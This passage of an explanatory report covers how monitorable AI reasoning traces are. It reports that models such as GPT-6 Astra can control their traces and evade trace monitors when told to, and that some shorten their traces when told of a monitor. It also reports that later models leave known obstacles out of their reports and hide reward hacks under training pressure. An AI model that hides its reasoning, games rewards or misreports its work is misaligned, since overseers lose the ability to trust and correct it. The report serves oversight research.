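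Tests by UK AISI suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may also have grown about tenfold. Any intermediate interpretations it forms during such tasks leave no text to inspect. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a mode with reasoning switched off, but a model that needs less written reasoning may produce less of it anyway.

Another concern is that models may be able to control what appears in their traces. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control of their traces as good news, because it suggested that they would also struggle to hide their reasoning. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about what its trace should look like 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When a prompt told Astra not to think about a trivia question, it wrote in its trace about sunlight on a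 desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. In one evaluation, however, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its trace disproportionately. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the risk of missing a revision is probably greatest on tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

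### Other developers and later models

According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models" but considers its traces legible and informative. It also reports that Argon controls its traces no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for length. This is weak reassurance because, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its traces than any current model.

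Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. It found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview when it used the most effective prompt. It also consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its automated audits, although Davies and Bearman note that the scores are improving in more powerful models.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to highlights quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent that does this might correct its reading of "delivery" without telling the user that it had already paid in full. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's trace monitoring has lost its value where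 it matters most, or soon will, but accepts that monitors with access to both traces and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage.

### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

Monitorability, unlike faithfulness, depends on what a particular monitor can detect. Li and colleagues ran two case studies to show that evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

In one study, open models analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found and removed a direction in one model's activations linked to identifying a vulnerability. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions, which is modest evidence that the model used what it wrote. But a jury of three language models judged the analyses poorly, even when given the code, the trace and the correct answer. It chose the right one of three labels 42% of the time, while always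 choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the models tested, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In the other study, a hint from an apparent authority sometimes changed a model's answer. A monitor correctly separated the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism, so the monitor's success did not establish whether the traces were faithful.

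Both studies are small, but the distinction matters when an auditor reports a revision. The auditor needs one test to show that a reader can find the change in the trace, and another to show that the trace explains why the model changed. Li and colleagues propose specifying, for every such claim, the property it concerns, the tier of access behind it, and which links the researchers tested and which they assumed.

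### How training can make traces less informative

If a developer rewards a model for traces that look confident, the model can earn the reward by making fewer mistakes, or by making the same mistakes without writing "wait". A reward that depends on the text is not a reliable way to tell these cases apart. Any training that scores the content of a trace therefore risks removing the signs of revision without reducing the mistakes, even when the developer only wants tidier reasoning.

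Cheng quotes an experiment from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put pressure on the trace, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. (A reward hack exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.) In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is direct evidence that the pressure changed what the model wrote, but it comes from one small run and concerns cheating, so the effect on honest corrections could differ.

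Traces can also become less useful without such pressure. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models reason better without a trace when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase models' control over their traces. Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor, but acknowledge that reasoning without a trace and control over the trace are both imperfect proxies. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore asks all the leading developers to publish how prediction accuracy relates to what their models can do without a trace.

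Training may also be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor to score them. It improved monitorability in three models whose traces researchers had deliberately degraded. But a trace can be fully informative about the final penalty and still omit the abandoned reading of "delivery", so this reward might not preserve revisions.

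### Reasoning without text

Latent reasoning models never put their intermediate steps into words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies one with 3.5 billion parameters, which passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly before it answers. The researchers used 30 passes on each of 260 four-option questions, with the options in 25 different orders. The model reversed its answer in 32% of cases.

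The model's developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so it can produce an answer from the state after any pass. This let the researchers see what it would answer if stopped at each point, without adding a request that might influence the answer. When asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm".

The paper reports 34% higher accuracy in cases with a reversal, without specifying whether this is relative or in percentage points. It is almost certainly relative. Since 52% of reversals ended on the correct answer, a gap of 34 points would put accuracy without a reversal at 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options. A relative difference would put it at about 39%. The two groups may contain different questions, so the difference doesn't prove that reversing improved the answers.

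In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as "fish" is to "starfish". The paper compares this with a chance rate of 25%, but its breakdown of abandoned answers includes only the three wrong options, so a third is a fairer baseline. The breakdown also has no category for cases where the model abandoned the right answer, which an auditor would need to count to judge whether reversals helped overall.

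### Looped models

A looped model also reuses its layers, but it can still write a trace. If it has L layers and runs through them T times for each token, its effective depth is L × T. Extra loops allow more computation between written tokens. Press reports in September 2026 described GPT-6 Astra as a looped model. OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this when Davies and Bearman updated their audit, and draganover still called Astra "reportedly" looped on 5 December.

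In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether looping makes traces less informative. They used two small open models from the Ouro family, which let researchers vary the number of loops. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor judged whether the model acknowledged in its trace that it had relied on the guess. The table shows the smaller model's monitorability scores when the prompt also told the model to hide what had influenced it.

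| Task | Four loops (the default) | Eight loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no clear decline. Changes in the models' success rate did not explain the drop. In some traces from deeper loops, the model presented the user's guess as an independent check on its answer, or left the guess out. Wang and colleagues found no systematic difference in monitorability between looped models and ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

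No one has therefore shown that looping alone explains Astra's decline. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its trace. But Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without a trace, which could reduce monitorability in another way.

### What probes could replace

OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives that include monitoring based on activations. A probe could still track a model's likely answer, or its reading of a term, when the trace is short or empty. In a looped model, researchers might also apply a probe between loops. In the delivery case, a probe might detect the change from "dispatch" to "receipt" even if the model wrote neither word.

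A probe distinguishes only between the options that researchers trained it on, though. It would miss a third reading that nobody had anticipated.

Researchers also often take the labels for training a probe from the trace. Li and colleagues labelled each step by whether it appeared in the written reasoning, and their probes did no better than classifiers that read the same text. If traces become uninformative, the labels will have to come from forced answers or from cases built to have a known correct interpretation.

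Replacing traces with probes would also make outsiders more dependent on the developer, because a probe needs activations that closed models don't expose. Without them, an auditor can still run the agent with and without the clause and compare the penalties. This would show whether the final answer depends on the clause, but not whether the agent had already acted on the other reading.
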